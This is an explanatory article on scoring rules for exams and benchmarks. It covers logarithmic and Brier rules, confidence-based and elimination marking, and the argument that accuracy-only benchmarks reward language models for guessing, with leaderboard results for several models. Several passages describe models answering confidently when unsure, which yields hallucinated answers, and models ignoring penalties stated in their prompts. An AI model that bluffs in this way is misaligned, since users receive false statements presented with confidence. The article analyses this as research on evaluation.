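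The same thing can happen with real forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four sets of daily solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a lower average Brier loss than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193), but its logarithmic loss was infinite, while Trinity's was 0.587. Logarithmic loss becomes infinite if even one outcome occurs that the forecaster gave zero probability.

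The economist Reinhard Selten objected that the logarithmic rule treats giving zero probability to something extremely unlikely as "an unforgivable sin". He also thought it too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, since there is rarely a good reason to choose one in 100,000 over one in 10 billion.

McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, replies that people can easily avoid an infinite loss by never reporting exactly 0. Even giving the true outcome a probability of one in a trillion leads to a loss of only about 28. And a person who really gave something zero probability would be willing to lose any number of bets on it. This is a reasonable defence when people can report very small probabilities. But if they can report only whole percentages, someone who is 99.9% sure must choose between understating their confidence and risking an infinite loss. An examiner can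 prevent infinite losses by setting a lowest allowed report above 0% and a highest below 100%.

McCutcheon also defends the logarithmic rule for questions with three or more possible outcomes, where it is the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurs. He imagines tossing a coin and, only if it lands tails, rolling a die that may be biased. Amy and Beatrice both think heads is 70% likely, but Amy thinks the die has a 1/3 chance of landing on six and Beatrice thinks the chance is 1/2. The coin lands heads, so the die isn't rolled and there is no evidence of who was right about it. The Brier rule, which adds up the squared errors for every outcome, still gives Amy a larger loss (0.14) than Beatrice (0.135), whereas the logarithmic rule gives them the same loss.

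No single rule suits every purpose, but examiners don't always have to choose one. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting each forecaster's average loss at every threshold. A forecaster whose loss is lower at all of them is better under every proper rule. In the solar flare data, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had a lower loss than the Korean agency throughout. If the curves cross, as Ana's and Ben's would, the better forecaster depends on which thresholds matter.

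### When people want something other than the highest expected score

Proper rules make honesty the best strategy only for people who want to maximise their expected score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. The payment is 100 minus 100 times the Brier loss. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 in either case. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers the certain 75, and so reports 50% instead of their true estimate.

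The distortion can be large. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, cites a 1971 calculation in which a person who was 90% sure would do best to report about 64%. Bickel's own calculations suggest that the distortion is usually small, and that the logarithmic rule is often the least affected, despite its unlimited losses. The distortion is smallest when each question is a small part of the total score, just as risk aversion has little effect on whether to answer one question in a long exam.

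Competition pushes reports in the opposite direction. In a model by Lichtendahl and Winkler that Bickel describes, two forecasters who care about beating each other report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. The same incentive leads candidates to guess when only the top score wins a prize.

Examiners who know exactly how someone values money or points can adjust the payments to make honesty optimal again, but they usually don't know this. Liu and Saona looked for rules that would be proper for people with any degree of risk aversion, under a standard model of risk aversion. Apart from special payments for claims of certainty, they found only two kinds. The first ignores the report, and the second pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome reported as more likely happens and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't. The second kind reveals only whether someone's confidence is above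 or below 50%, so it has the same limitation as a single guessing penalty.

Examiners can avoid this problem by rewarding people with chances to win a fixed prize instead of money. The analyst's honest report would give a 93.75% chance of the prize if the project succeeds and a 43.75% chance if it fails, for an overall chance of 81.25%. A report of 50% would give a 75% chance. Since the only possible outcomes are winning the prize or not, even a very cautious person should choose the honest report, which gives the better chance of winning.

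## What happens when exams ask for confidence as well as answers?

Examiners have tried asking students to choose a confidence level for each answer, strike out the options they believe are wrong, or give a probability to every option. These formats can make honesty the best strategy, but a small change in the marking scheme can remove that incentive.

### Confidence levels

The physiologist A. R. Gardner-Medwin introduced confidence-based marking, also called certainty-based marking, at University College London in 1994. Students answer each question and then choose a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3. A blank scores 0.

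| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −2 | −6 |

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected scores are

- level 1: p
- level 2: 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2
- level 3: 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6.

Levels 1 and 2 tie when p = 4p − 2, so p = 2/3. Levels 2 and 3 tie when 4p − 2 = 9p − 6, so p = 4/5. A student should therefore choose level 1 when less than 67% sure, level 2 between 67% and 80%, and level 3 above 80%. Leaving a question blank is never better than answering at level 1, which can't lose marks.

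The same thresholds follow from the guessing penalty. Moving from level 1 to level 2 gains one point if the answer is right and loses two if it is wrong, so L = 2 and the break-even confidence is 2/3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gains one more point if the answer is right and loses four more if it is wrong, so L = 4 and the break-even confidence is 4/5.

Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence-Based Marking*, warns against a similar-looking scheme that deducts 1, 2 or 3 marks for a wrong answer at the three levels. The expected score at level c is c(2p − 1), so anyone more than 50% sure should choose level 3, and anyone less sure should leave the question blank. Students who took a teacher's advice and used level 1 or 2 when unsure would lose marks to bolder classmates.

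UCL used the scheme mainly for true-false questions, where a student's preferred answer always seems at least 50% likely. For questions with more options, Gardner-Medwin tried lighter penalties of 1 and 4 at levels 2 and 3, which lower the thresholds to 50% and 75%. But in more than 10,000 practice answers, beginners' instinctive choices seemed to fit the original thresholds better.

Students rarely think about the levels as probabilities, but on average they use them well. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, analysed 107 anonymous practice sessions on true-false physiology questions. Students were right 56% of the time at level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3, each within the range where that level was the best choice. Men chose level 3 for 58% of their answers and women for 31%, but the men also got more questions right, and accuracy at each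 level was nearly the same for both. In four sessions, however, students were clearly overconfident at level 3.

Students were more cautious in real exams than in practice. In *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking*, Gardner-Medwin (2006) reports on 17 medical exams, each with over 300 students and 250 to 300 true-false questions. If a student's accuracy at a given confidence level fell outside the range where that level scores best, he recalculated the score as if the student had chosen the right level. Correcting for underconfidence raised the score by more than 2% on 18% of papers, while correcting for overconfidence did so on only 3%.

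The confidence-based scores were more reliable than number-right scores, with a Cronbach's alpha (a standard estimate of reliability) of 0.924 compared with 0.887. But they aren't necessarily a more valid measure of knowledge, because students can also differ consistently in how cautious they are.

Gardner-Medwin therefore used scores on half the questions to predict the number of right answers on the other half. The correlation was 0.829 for confidence-based scores and 0.814 for number-right scores. By the usual formula for the effect of test length, a number-right exam would need about a quarter more questions to match the confidence-based correlation. In the bottom third of each class, where students are most at risk of failing, confidence-based scoring raised the correlation from 0.428 to 0.460. These figures include the recalculated scores, so uncorrected scores might not predict as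 well.

### Striking out wrong options

Elimination scoring, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs developed in the 1950s, lets students show partial knowledge by striking out every option they believe is wrong instead of choosing one answer. On a four-option question, they earn a third of a point for each wrong option they strike out and lose a full point if they strike out the right answer.

A student answering the earlier question about the capital of Burkina Faso might know that it isn't Cape Town, and think Ouagadougou is 50% likely, Nouakchott 30% and Douala 20%. Striking out Cape Town is sure to earn a third of a point. Striking out Douala too gains an average of 0.8 × 1/3 − 0.2 = 0.07 points, but striking out Nouakchott as well loses an average of 0.07 points, so the student should strike out only the first two. In general, an option with probability q of being right is worth striking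 out if (1 − q)/3 is greater than q, which means q is below 1/4.

Under this rule, a student who narrows a question to two equally likely options earns 2/3 of a point, while guessing between them under formula scoring earns 1/3 on average. Average scores therefore rise, and the examiner has to set harder questions or a higher pass mark.

KU Leuven avoids this with an adapted rule, which De Laet and colleagues describe. On a four-option question, striking out one, two or three wrong options earns 1/9, 1/3 or 1 point. Any answer that strikes out the right option loses 1/3. The student in the example would have these expected scores:

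| Options struck out | Traditional rule | Adapted rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Cape Town | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Cape Town and Douala | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| All except Ouagadougou | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under the adapted rule, the expected score is (4a − 1)/3, where a is the average probability of the options the student has not eliminated. That average is highest when only the most likely option is left, so a student who wants the highest expected score should choose a single answer, just as under formula scoring. Leaving several options never raises the expected score, but it doesn't lower it if the student finds them equally likely, and it lets cautious students take a small certain gain instead of gambling.

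Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, tried the adapted rule in real exams with 683 medical students. Each student took one exam under this rule and another under formula scoring. With elimination, more than 95% of students expressed doubt at least once, and on average they did so on 15% to 19% of the questions. The share of questions left blank was about 5 percentage points lower than under formula scoring. In gynaecology, where women had left more blanks than men under formula scoring, elimination greatly reduced the difference. Average scores did not differ significantly between the rules after adjustment for students' general ability.

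Students also gave fewer single answers, which the researchers take as indirect evidence of less guessing. They acknowledge that cautious students may instead have expressed doubt even when they were fairly sure. In the example, a cautious student loses an average of 0.13 points by keeping both Ouagadougou and Nouakchott as possible answers.

Most of the 183 students who answered a later questionnaire agreed that elimination took more time. Some complained about having to fill in a circle for every option even when they knew the answer. The students reported less stress with elimination than with formula scoring, but their preference for elimination was not statistically significant. In an earlier survey by De Laet and colleagues, 78% of 134 engineering students preferred elimination.

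It is unclear whether elimination makes scores more reliable. Vanderoost and colleagues did not measure reliability for the adapted rule. They cite two studies of the traditional rule that found little or no improvement and two that found some.

### Probabilities for every option

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti wanted tests to measure partial knowledge fully by asking for probabilities. *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity* (2004) quotes his 1965 claim: "Partial knowledge exists. To detect it is necessary and feasible."

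Shuford and Massengill (1966), in *Decision-Theoretic Psychometrics*, compared how well six scoring procedures could distinguish guessing from greater knowledge. They favoured "admissible probability measurement", in which students give probabilities and the examiner scores them with a strictly proper rule. Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, proposed running such tests by computer. They hoped students would learn to express uncertainty in numbers and find it easier to learn other subjects.

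Bickel used this format with a logarithmic rule in decision-analysis courses. On a four-option question, the score is 1 + log₄(p), where p is the probability the student gave to the right answer.

| Probability given to the right answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 70% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 10% | −0.66 |
| 1% | −2.32 |
| 0 | minus infinity |

Someone with no idea can give each option 25% and score exactly zero whichever one is correct. The student in the Burkina Faso example should report roughly 50%, 30% and 20%, but keep a little for Cape Town. Giving it 1% lowers the score by less than 0.01 points if one of the other cities is correct, and prevents an infinite loss if the student has misremembered and Cape Town is correct.

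Bickel enforced the infinite loss for giving zero probability to a right answer. A student who did this on the midterm or a quiz had to drop the course or fail it. Students could protect themselves beforehand by asking him to replace every zero with a small number of their choice. If they chose 0.001, they would lose about 27 points for such a mistake on his 15-question, 100-point midterm.

He also limited the effect of risk aversion by making the midterm only about 20% of the final grade. He calculated that even a very cautious student would then have no reason to shift a probability by more than about 3 percentage points.

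Bickel learned things from the probabilities that ordinary answers would have hidden. In one class of 166 Stanford graduate students, 81% thought the right answer to one question was the most likely, but the average probability they gave it was only 69%. On another question, the class gave the right answer a probability of less than 25% on average and thought one of the wrong answers was more than twice as likely. They would have scored better by reporting complete ignorance, and Bickel knew which misconception to discuss with them.

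*Experiential Learning and Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2009) reports on 1,030 students who gave 61,800 probabilities over five semesters. The probabilities were mostly well calibrated, but students were overconfident when they gave probabilities above 90%. Confident mistakes could lose a student many marks, and one who was very sure of his knowledge scored −50. Some students who expressed considerable doubt earned some of the highest marks because they judged their limited knowledge well.

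These results are encouraging, but the students were unusually well suited to this kind of exam. They were learning about probability, practised with weekly quizzes, and had chosen to stay in the course after hearing about the scoring on the first day. Some others dropped the course then, though Bickel doesn't know why. Pooling everyone's probabilities can also make the errors of overconfident and underconfident students cancel out.

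### Why these formats remain rare

Gardner-Medwin calls it a puzzle that students accept confidence-based marking so readily while so few teachers use it. Students' reactions elsewhere have been more mixed than at UCL:

- Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022), in *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, tested it on 89 students in Ljubljana, 49 of whom completed the questionnaires. They found that 94% considered it useful and 78% fair, but several expected it to make graded exams more stressful.
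- Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019), in *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, found no effect on the exam scores of 389 Dutch students. Among the 159 who answered a survey, 43% wanted to use it again and 33% didn't. This was a weak test of its effect on learning, because each student used it in only one of 13 practice modules.
- Schoendorfer and Emmett (2012), in *Use of certainty-based marking in a second-year medical student cohort*, offered optional practice questions to 400 students in Queensland. Only 8% to 15% used them each week, compared with at least 40% in the previous module. But in the third week the questions were in the ordinary format and only 9% used them, so confidence marking can't be the whole explanation.

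Some of the obstacles come from software and unfamiliarity rather than from the scoring rules. A quarter of the Dutch students disliked the extra mouse clicks, and the Leuven students disliked the extra circles. Better software could fix both. Moodle is a widely used teaching platform, and its 2022 guide, *Using certainty-based marking*, says teachers need a plugin to see the results. Unless an administrator also changes a setting, the gradebook can show most students as having scored 100%. Only one of the Ljubljana students had come across the method before, but practice can remove that unfamiliarity.

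In Queensland, 67% of the students who gave feedback said confidence marking took longer, and 76% said they had to consider their certainty on every question. The method is meant to make students reflect in this way, so the extra time is only partly an administrative problem. Examiners who want that reflection may have to ask fewer questions, which would offset some of the gain in reliability.

One objection to the rule itself is that cautious students will lose marks, and the University of Nottingham's *Certainty based marking* warns teachers about this. A student who is 90% sure of each answer but always chooses level 1 expects 0.9 points per question instead of 2.1. Gardner-Medwin found no significant gender differences in how 331 practised students used the levels, but cautious students could still lose marks. Feedback can teach them to use higher levels, and his recalculated scores restored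 some of the lost marks.

Another proper rule can remove the infinite losses, but it may produce scores that a teacher would find hard to defend to the students affected. Stanford's undergraduate decision-analysis course used the quadratic rule, which also counts the probabilities given to wrong options. When Bickel rescored five years of midterms with this rule, about 6% of students on a typical question would have scored lower than a classmate who had given the right answer a smaller probability.

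The most common worry in Ljubljana was that someone with fewer right answers could get a better grade. Running the exam differently cannot prevent this, because the rule deliberately rewards students for knowing which of their answers are reliable. Moodle's guide describes a compromise that makes confidence a small adjustment to the percentage of right answers. A student with 80% right would average 1.2 marks per question by choosing the best single confidence level for every answer. If the student averages 1.5 by separating reliable answers from doubtful ones, the extra 0.3 marks add 3 percentage points and raise the final score to 83%.

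Whether confidence should count depends on what the exam is for. Gardner-Medwin argues that a lucky guess isn't knowledge and that a firm misconception is far worse than admitted ignorance. This argument is strong in medicine. Bickel thinks probability scoring suits a course on decisions under uncertainty, but accepts that it may not suit one on European history before the Renaissance.

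## Do accuracy benchmarks reward language models for guessing?

Developers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks measure accuracy, so a model scores the same for a wrong answer as for "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech argue that this is one reason models still hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

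### Why a model never gains by abstaining

Kalai and colleagues consider a grader that scores each response 1 or 0, with abstentions always scoring 0. Even if the model doesn't know which answer is right, at least one candidate has a nonzero probability of being right, so giving the most likely one has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is the break-even rule with L = 0, so t = 0.

How much a model gains by guessing depends on the questions. Suppose two models each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 ten-option questions, the format of the academic test MMLU-Pro. The first abstains on the remaining 400 and scores 60%. The second guesses blindly on them and averages 64%. If the answers were birthdays instead, 400 blind guesses would yield about one correct answer, and the second model's lead would shrink to a tenth of a percentage point. Under the theorem, the model should still guess,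 but it gains much only when there are few options or it has some partial knowledge.

### How ten popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked the scoring of ten popular benchmarks.

| What the grader checks | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The right option or the exact answer | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR |
| Equivalence to a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) |
| The right option or an equivalent answer, depending on the question | Humanity's Last Exam |
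| Whether a software fix passes its tests | SWE-bench |
| Whether the response follows checkable instructions | IFEval |
| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 10 | WildBench |

Nine of the ten benchmarks grade responses as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, which tests models on requests from real users. The researchers think its marking guide may still rate "I don't know" below a "fair" response that contains a hallucination.

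Language models grade four of these benchmarks and sometimes accept wrong answers, which adds to the reward for bluffing. If a grader passes 5% of wrong answers, a model with no chance of being right still earns an average of 0.05 points by making up an answer.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers chose well-known ones. But well-known benchmarks are the most relevant to an argument about incentives, because developers have the most to gain from doing well on them.

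### Stating a confidence target

The proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the prompt. The examiner would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the ordinary guessing penalty, except that the examiner chooses the break-even confidence t first and calculates the penalty L from it.

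Kalai and colleagues suggest confidence targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. The penalties for a wrong answer should be 1, 3 and 9, but the preprint misprints the 3 as 2. An examiner who copied the mistake would tell models to answer only if they were at least 75% sure, while the break-even confidence would be 67%. A model that was 70% sure would then gain an average of 0.1 points by answering against the instruction.

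Researchers had penalised errors in earlier tests of hallucination, usually without telling the model. A model that does not know the penalty cannot work out the best strategy. If it is 70% sure of an answer, it should give the answer when the penalty L is 1 and abstain when L is 9, so no fixed rule for when to answer is best in both cases. When the penalty is hidden, the ranking therefore depends partly on which models' rules happen to suit it. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can in principle do best at every setting, provided that it adjusts when it answers.

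Kalai and colleagues also differ from earlier work in proposing to put the penalties in established benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, and not only in special tests of hallucination. They contrast hallucination with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which one dedicated test can discourage because a model loses no points on other tests by dropping the word. But a model that learns to abstain loses points on every benchmark that measures accuracy, so its developer has to weigh one better result on a hallucination test against many slightly worse results on tests that get more attention.

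### Two OpenAI models under three penalties

OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on about half of them, while o4-mini answered nearly all. The last three rows of the table show those results rescored, in points per 100 questions.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
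|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Score with L = 0 | 24 | 22 |
| Score with L = 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with L = 3 | −201 | −56 |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini first, but both penalties put it far behind, and a much smaller penalty would be enough to reverse the ranking. For every 100 questions, o4-mini got two more right than the newer model and 49 more wrong. With a penalty of L per error, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L and the newer model scores 22 − 26L. These are equal when L = 2/49, or about 0.04, so o4-mini scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than about a twenty-fifth of the credit for a right answer. Formula scoring on a four-option exam deducts 1/3 of a point per error, about eight times as much.

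With L = 1 or L = 3, a model that always abstained would score 0, more than either model. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, just short of the 50% it would need to break even with L = 1. Neither model was told about a penalty, so the rescored results show what their usual behaviour would earn. A model that could adjust its threshold for answering might do better.

### A benchmark that deducts points for errors

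AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses a penalty of L = 1 (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains scores 0.

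Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, then added new ones, so scores aren't directly comparable with those from the previous version. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also reports accuracy and a hallucination rate. The company defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right, including those it left unanswered. If A is the accuracy and H the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is H(1 − A), and the main score is

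A − H(1 − A).

At the start of November 2026, shortly before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%. Combined with its score in the formula, that implies an accuracy of about 58.6%, with only about 4.6% of the questions wrong.

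These two models therefore swap ranks, as OpenAI's did. Fable 5.1 leads by about 9 points with no penalty and trails by 8 with L = 1. With L = 3, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. The ranking reverses at a penalty of roughly half a point, much higher than for the OpenAI pair, because Fable 5.1's extra answers are right far more often than o4-mini's.

AA-Omniscience also counts towards a more prominent ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic and Google both cite this index, and that Fable 5.2 took first place with 65. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate another 5%. On the November figures, Gemini 4 Carbon would get about 10.3 index points from these two parts and Fable 5.1 about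 8.4. The index is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since it includes a penalty for errors in a ranking that developers care about.

However, this combination can slightly lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly. Suppose Fable 5.1 gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and leaves 10 without a full answer. If it then gives the right answer to one of those 10, its accuracy rises to 69%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 22/32 to 22/31. Together, these changes lower its index score by about a hundredth of a point. A plain guessing penalty can't have this effect, because a right answer always adds a point.

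Much of the rest of the index still gives no credit for abstaining. On HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, models report their confidence, but the score depends only on whether the answer is right. Other tests that Artificial Analysis runs penalise errors strictly but don't score them below a blank answer. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, any material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero, even if the rest of the work is good. A model that would have failed the task anyway therefore loses no marks by inventing something.

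### How an accurate model can have a high hallucination rate

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* reported that the model had the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The article concluded that the best models weren't improving and were only giving wrong answers more confidently.

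The 86% is the share of wrong answers among the questions GPT-5.5 did not get right, not among all the answers it gave. Out of 100 questions, the model got 57 right and gave wrong answers to about 37 of the other 43. It therefore answered about 94 questions fully, and about 61% of those answers were right. That is still a lot of errors, but the rise in accuracy was a real improvement, which the article's conclusion leaves out.

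A model that gives few wrong answers can still have a high hallucination rate, because the rate is calculated only over the questions it didn't answer correctly. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 9 wrong and abstains on 1, its hallucination rate is 90% (9 of 10). A model that gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 60 has a rate of only 25% (20 of 80), although it gives more than twice as many wrong answers.

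The hallucination rate also depends on how often a model abstains, so a model that knows almost nothing can have a very low rate if it nearly always abstains. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more of the questions it is unsure about than its predecessor, Fable 5, did. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Fable 5.1, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Fable 5. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave about 1.8 more right answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones. At L = 1 these cancel, and Artificial Analysis found that the two models scored the same. At L = 3 the older model would be ahead by about 3.6 points.

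### Exam scoring methods on 31 models

*Check The Scoreboard* (Balepur et al., 2026) tested 31 models with six scoring methods from education. It used multiple-choice questions from ARC (school science), MMLU (57 college subjects) and SuperGPQA (285 graduate topics). It also reworded the ordinary accuracy prompt to see how much the wording alone would change the ranking.

Formula scoring and Gardner-Medwin's three confidence levels ranked the models much as accuracy did. The ranking changed more when models had to strike out wrong options, give a probability for each option, or keep answering until they found the right one.

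Heavier penalties could still change the rankings, but the study doesn't test them. Its penalty on four-option questions is a third of a point, compared with the 1, 3 or 9 points proposed by Kalai and colleagues. Formula scoring gives models, like human test-takers, no reason to abstain if they judge their chances correctly, and without abstentions the ranking can't change. The models rarely abstained on ARC and MMLU.

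The result for confidence levels has a similar explanation. If every model always chose the top level, the ranking would again match accuracy, and the models did state high confidence on ARC and MMLU, though less so on the harder SuperGPQA.

Asking for probabilities or eliminations can reveal differences between models that choose the same option. One may give it a probability of 40% and another 95%, or one may be able to rule out options that the other can't. But part of the change in ranking may come from the unfamiliar task. Balepur and colleagues checked whether models struck out the option they had chosen under the ordinary instructions, and whether they gave that option the highest probability. Smaller models and those that didn't reason at length before answering tended to contradict themselves more. A model can therefore get a low elimination score because it handled the format badly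 rather than because it lacked partial knowledge.

The methods also revealed behaviour that accuracy scores don't show. The stronger GPT-5 models rarely abstained and readily changed their answers when told they were wrong. Command-R+, a weaker model, often abstained, and Llama 3.1 tended not to strike out options.

### Do benchmarks keep hallucination going?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations originate in pretraining rather than in benchmarks. During pretraining, a model learns the patterns of a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

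*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that benchmarks matter at the next stage, post-training, when developers refine the model and could teach it to abstain. It claims that they don't teach this thoroughly because abstaining would lower the model's benchmark scores. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of the paper that evaluations "do not directly cause" hallucinations.

Testing a finished model doesn't change it, so benchmarks can influence models only through developers' decisions. Developers might reward only right answers during training, or release whichever version has the highest accuracy. The theorem about abstaining shows that both choices would favour guessing, but not how often developers make them. The preprint doesn't include an experiment in which new scoring rules change a model's behaviour.

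Some evidence does point to post-training. The preprint reprints an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some responses over others. The incentive account predicts this timing, but rewards based on human raters' preferences could also damage calibration, even if developers ignored benchmarks.

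OpenAI's release of gpt-5-thinking-mini is evidence that the pressure to guess has limits. The company released the model even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA and, by its own account, accuracy dominated the leaderboards at the time. Developers evidently have other reasons to reduce errors, such as keeping customers' trust.

AA-Omniscience allows a rough before-and-after comparison. When it appeared in November 2025, only a few leading models scored above 0, and only slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later the best score was 54, on a version with the easiest questions removed. Google's hallucination rates fell especially far, from 50% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview (reported by Money.it) to 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon on the newer questions. Google may have been responding to the benchmark or, equally possibly, to complaints from users.

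Anthropic's hallucination rates rose over part of the same period. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did. Its hallucination rate rose by 14 percentage points to 50%, but its main score improved by 7 points. Fable 5.1 also had a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, and its overall score did not fall. These cases are compatible with the incentive account, because a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer gives developers no reason to discourage answers that are right at least half the time.

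Accuracy benchmarks plausibly encourage guessing, but the size of the effect is unknown. Training copies of one model with and without a penalty for wrong answers would show whether the reward changes its behaviour, but not how much public leaderboards influence the rewards developers choose.

### Objections to penalties

One objection is that users want answers. A chatbot that says "I don't know" to half of all factual questions may lose users to one that always answers. The 31-model study provides a little support for this. Answering until correct, which gives no credit for abstaining and rewards a model for trying again, was the scoring method that best predicted which models users preferred on LLM Arena, a site where people vote between responses. But voters may not notice that a response is wrong, so their votes are weak evidence that they would knowingly choose a false answer over an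 admission that the model doesn't know.

A penalty doesn't have to make a model silent. Kalai and colleagues include a confidence target of zero, at which the prompt asks for a best guess even if the model is unsure. That suits someone who is brainstorming or can check the answer in seconds, while a target of 90% suits someone who can't check it and would be harmed by a mistake. This approach works well if models can switch between the two targets on request, but a model that has only learned to abstain more often will frustrate users who want a guess.

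Another objection is that hallucinations have many causes that scoring can't remove. The preprint lists several, including false statements in the training text, problems too hard for any computer to solve quickly, and questions unlike anything the model has seen. It also notes that models read text in chunks, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1 counted them correctly by reasoning step by step, without any change to the scoring.

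Other factors can also have a large effect on hallucination rates. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that on HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company. Longer reasoning sometimes failed to help, because it led to longer answers with more claims that could be wrong.

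Kalai and colleagues reply that abstaining can prevent an error whatever its cause. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model that finds nothing useful still scores more on average by guessing than by abstaining. This reply holds for wrong answers to which the model assigns a low probability of being right, but not for a falsehood that it learned from its training text and rates as 99% likely, because it would give that answer even with a penalty of 9. Developers therefore need both penalties and better knowledge, since the two reduce different errors.

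Critics can also object that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. A date that is wrong by one day counts the same as an invented court case. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful answer to a question about Kalai's birthday, but it is neither a full answer nor an abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their own scheme a "false trichotomy". They argue that the usual alternative is a false dichotomy that makes no allowance for doubt, and that three categories are practical and objective enough for existing benchmarks. Artificial Analysis goes slightly further, with a grade for partial answers, though these neither gain nor lose points in its main score.

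That defence is reasonable for short factual questions, but weaker for long responses. Under the preprint's definition, a biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like one that is wrong throughout. The researchers suggest counting the errors in such cases. If a grader also gave credit for each true claim, the break-even rule would apply to each claim, and a model would do best to include only the claims it was sure enough about.

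## Do language models follow a penalty stated in the prompt?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which works only if models act on the rule. Researchers have given such rules to a few dozen language models, and most of the models changed their behaviour too little or not at all.

### Three requirements

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, divides the task into three requirements. Abstaining must be an available reply, the model must compare its chance of being right with the threshold t, and it must have a usable estimate of that chance and use it.

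A high abstention rate shows only that the model can abstain. If a model abstains on 90% of questions at every value of the threshold t, it is not using the threshold. It may also be abstaining on the wrong questions.

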